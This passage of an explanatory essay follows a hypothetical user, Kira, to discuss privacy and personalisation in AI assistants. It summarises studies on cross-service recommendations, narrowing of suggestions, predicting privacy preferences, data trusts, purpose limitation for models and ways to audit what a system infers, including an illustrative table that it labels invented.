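Kira could instead download her records from shops and social networks and have her own assistant use them. Wang, Lin and colleagues tested this with 15 people and an assistant built on Anthropic's Claude (*LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries*, 2026). In one task, the assistant had to pick out each person's future Amazon purchases from a list that included 40 other products. With only the person's Amazon records, its top five choices included a real purchase 86.6% of the time. Adding Google records raised this to 90.0%.

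In a second task, participants judged YouTube videos without knowing which records the assistant had used to choose them. They wanted to watch 53.3% of the videos it chose using only their YouTube history, and 61.6% when it also had records from other services. The gain was largest for suggestions outside their usual viewing, from 45.3% to 58.3%.

These results show that a person's records from different services complement one another. They don't show that she could do better than Amazon or YouTube, because the researchers compared the assistant only with the same assistant given fewer records. Those companies' systems also learn from millions of other customers. The researchers acknowledge that a user on her own lacks this information, but argue that language models have absorbed part of it from their training text, which Kira can't change.

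Running the model in the cloud creates a further difficulty. If Kira sends it all her records, one AI company sees more of her life than any shop or social network did. The participants removed identifying details first, but Staab and colleagues showed that ordinary text still reveals a good deal after that. According to the paper, models on people's own devices should eventually solve this problem. Until those models are good enough, this design gives Kira control over what she shares but could lead her to share more with a single company.

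### The risk of fitting her too well

A system that knows someone's tastes may stop showing her anything else. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected models' suggestions for 50 varied user profiles across 100 requests for advice, and identified which suggestions would be useful to each user. GPT-5.4 mentioned 87% of the useful options without a profile, but only 34% with one.

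A shorter list can be better advice, so this fall isn't entirely bad. The omissions varied with users' gender, age and health, which is more worrying. The size of the effect is uncertain, since a separate analysis in the same paper estimated that a profile reduced the share of useful options by only about 5.5 percentage points. Asking the models to first consider whether they needed the personal information helped only a little.

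Gârbacea, who supports personalisation, warns that it could lock people into their present values by making those values so comfortable that they never consider different ones. The proposed solution is to adapt style, tone and level of detail freely, take more care with politics and other questions of value, and never adapt facts or safety information. Advice, such as holiday suggestions, falls between these categories because adapting it changes more than tone.

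An assistant could reserve some suggestions for things outside a user's profile. Suppose eight of every ten suggestions match Kira's known tastes, the other two come from a general list, and she likes one in five of those. After five sets of ten, there is an 89% chance that she will have found at least one new thing she likes.

People who are unsure what they want may also do better with less personalisation. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025) concludes that users sometimes have reason to seek less of it even when they aren't concerned about privacy. For example, if Kira keeps booking beach resorts and regretting it, an assistant that copies her choices will keep suggesting them, while one with different preferences might not.

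Withholding her data keeps Kira's assistant from repeating her past choices, but relying on the average of other people's preferences can also narrow people's views. Gârbacea cites research in which essays that stayed neutral on contested questions became nearly 70% more common after extensive use of language models.

### Guessing what she wants to keep private

An assistant that writes to other people on Kira's behalf also has to guess what she would want it to reveal. *CIDER* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collected data on such decisions from 169 people. Each person considered about ten situations, such as a coach telling a friend about an athlete's medical problem, and judged nine versions of the message for each, ranging from vague and anonymous to detailed and named. They accepted 50% of the messages overall, 74% of the vaguest anonymous versions and 29% of the most detailed named ones.

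The researchers then asked 12 language models to predict these answers. With no history from the person, the models were right between 51% and 62% of the time. The best of them, GPT-5.4, improved from 62% to 72% when given the person's answers for six other situations. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so about 12 of the model's 22 percentage points above guessing came from general knowledge about people.

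To provide the other ten, Kira would have to give the assistant 54 answers about what she wants to keep private. She might prefer to do this on her own device, but the smaller open models that could run there were right at most about 65% of the time.

Starting from the average is riskier here than for writing style. CIDER's participants agreed to have their privacy choices studied, and someone who withholds her data may well be stricter than they are. An assistant that followed the majority would send the vague anonymous version, although participants rejected it 26% of the time. If the assistant wrongly withholds something, Kira can share it later, but she can't take back something it wrongly reveals. The assistant should therefore share less than the average person would allow, and ask when unsure.

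In *Towards Aligning Personalized Conversational Recommendation Agents with Users' Privacy Preferences*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) suggest that an assistant could learn such wishes partly from behaviour, such as when a user rewords her questions to be less specific. This might spare her from giving the 54 answers, but her attempts to reveal less would become another source of data about her. They also mention earlier research that predicted people's privacy choices for smart devices from the choices of similar users.

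### Coalitions and trusts

None of the five designs gives Kira any say over the other million users' records. Those users could form a coalition that negotiates with the company on their behalf. A coalition would make it easier for them to refuse together, and in the two-person data market, refusing together could leave both people better off. In *Bottom-up Data Trusts* (2019), Sylvie Delacroix and Neil Lawrence propose a version based on trust law, in which trustees manage people's data rights and have a legal duty to act in those people's interests. People could choose between trusts with different policies.

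A coalition's trustees have a duty to its members, and Kira is not a member. Suppose 900,000 users join a coalition that wins each of them €10 a year. They are better off, but the assistant can predict Kira's preferences as well as before. She gains only if the coalition also negotiates limits on what the company may infer about outsiders, and its members may have little reason to give up money for that. Even if all the members refused to share their data, the company could still learn the patterns from the other 100,000 users. A coalition could reserve board seats for non-members, or its agreements could require a regulator's approval, but someone would still have to choose who represents people like Kira.

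People have tried pooling control of data on a small scale. MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative founded in 2015, lets people decide which research projects may use their health data. In 2019, the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, explored data trusts in three pilots on subjects such as food waste and the illegal wildlife trade. Neither was an attempt to bargain with an AI developer over what the developer could infer about people outside the group.

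### Limits on what a model may be for

A different remedy restricts the trained model rather than the records. The GDPR limits the purposes for which personal data can be used, but those limits may not apply to a model that contains no personal data. In *Regulating AI with Purpose Limitation for Models* (2024), Rainer Mühlhoff and Hannah Ruschemeier propose that a model should be used only for the purpose it was trained for. For example, if a hospital trained a model on its patients' records to detect depression, an insurer could not later use it to screen applicants.

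This would protect Kira without requiring her to join anything or even know about the model. Lawmakers and regulators would decide for her, so she would have the same influence as any other citizen, and they could still allow a use she objected to if most people liked it.

The main difficulty is that a general-purpose assistant has no narrow purpose. If the company declared that its model was for "helping users", almost any inference would fit that purpose. A regulator could instead limit particular uses of an inference. For instance, it could let the assistant estimate Kira's expertise to choose its wording, but not to choose advertisements or set prices.

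No general rule of this kind is in force, but the EU has banned some specific uses. Since February 2025, its AI Act has prohibited systems that use biometric data, such as images of faces, to infer a person's political opinions or sexual orientation. The ban applies whether or not the person contributed to the training data, but it does not cover systems that infer the same things from her messages.

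### Auditing predictions about people who shared nothing

A regulator can enforce such limits only if it can find out what a system infers. Salha-Galvan and Xu (2026), in *Privacy in Personalized AI Is a System Property*, argue that testing the model alone isn't enough, because an assistant also has memories, search tools and connections to other services. They want auditors to follow whole series of interactions, inspect what information moves inside the system, test for indirect leaks, and weigh privacy against usefulness. If an assistant looked up a medical appointment without mentioning it, an auditor who read only its answers would miss this.

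Their proposal mostly concerns information that a system already has about its users. For someone like Kira, an auditor would also need to separate what the system infers about her from what it could predict about anybody. The auditor could recruit 1,000 people who have never shared data with the company and ask them privately about a preference, such as whether they like quiet or loud holidays. Each person would then send the assistant one ordinary message on another subject, and the auditor would have the system predict that person's preference. The results in the table are invented.

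| What the system uses | Correct predictions |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing (the most common answer, for everyone) | 62% |
| Another volunteer's message | 60% |
| Her own message | 66% |
| Her own message, with a model trained without other users' chats | 63% |

Her message adds four percentage points to the most common answer, and three of them depend on other users' chats. The sampling error in these differences would be around one point, so the auditor could be fairly confident about a gap of three or four points but not one. The test would miss whatever the model learned from public text, because the model in the last row learned from that text too.

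The auditor should also check whether switching off memory works. The auditor could hold very different conversations on two test accounts, switch off memory on both, and then ask the same neutral question 100 times on each. If someone who reads only the replies can tell the accounts apart more often than chance, the system has kept information from the earlier conversations. The company's internal records could show whether the system also stored inferences that never affected an answer.

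People who refuse to share data even with an auditor are the hardest to include. Suppose 600 of 1,000 people approached take part, and the system predicts correctly for 66% of them. Its accuracy for all 1,000 could be from 40% to 80%, because nobody knows how well it predicts the other 400. If 900 took part with the same result, the range would narrow to between 59% and 69%.
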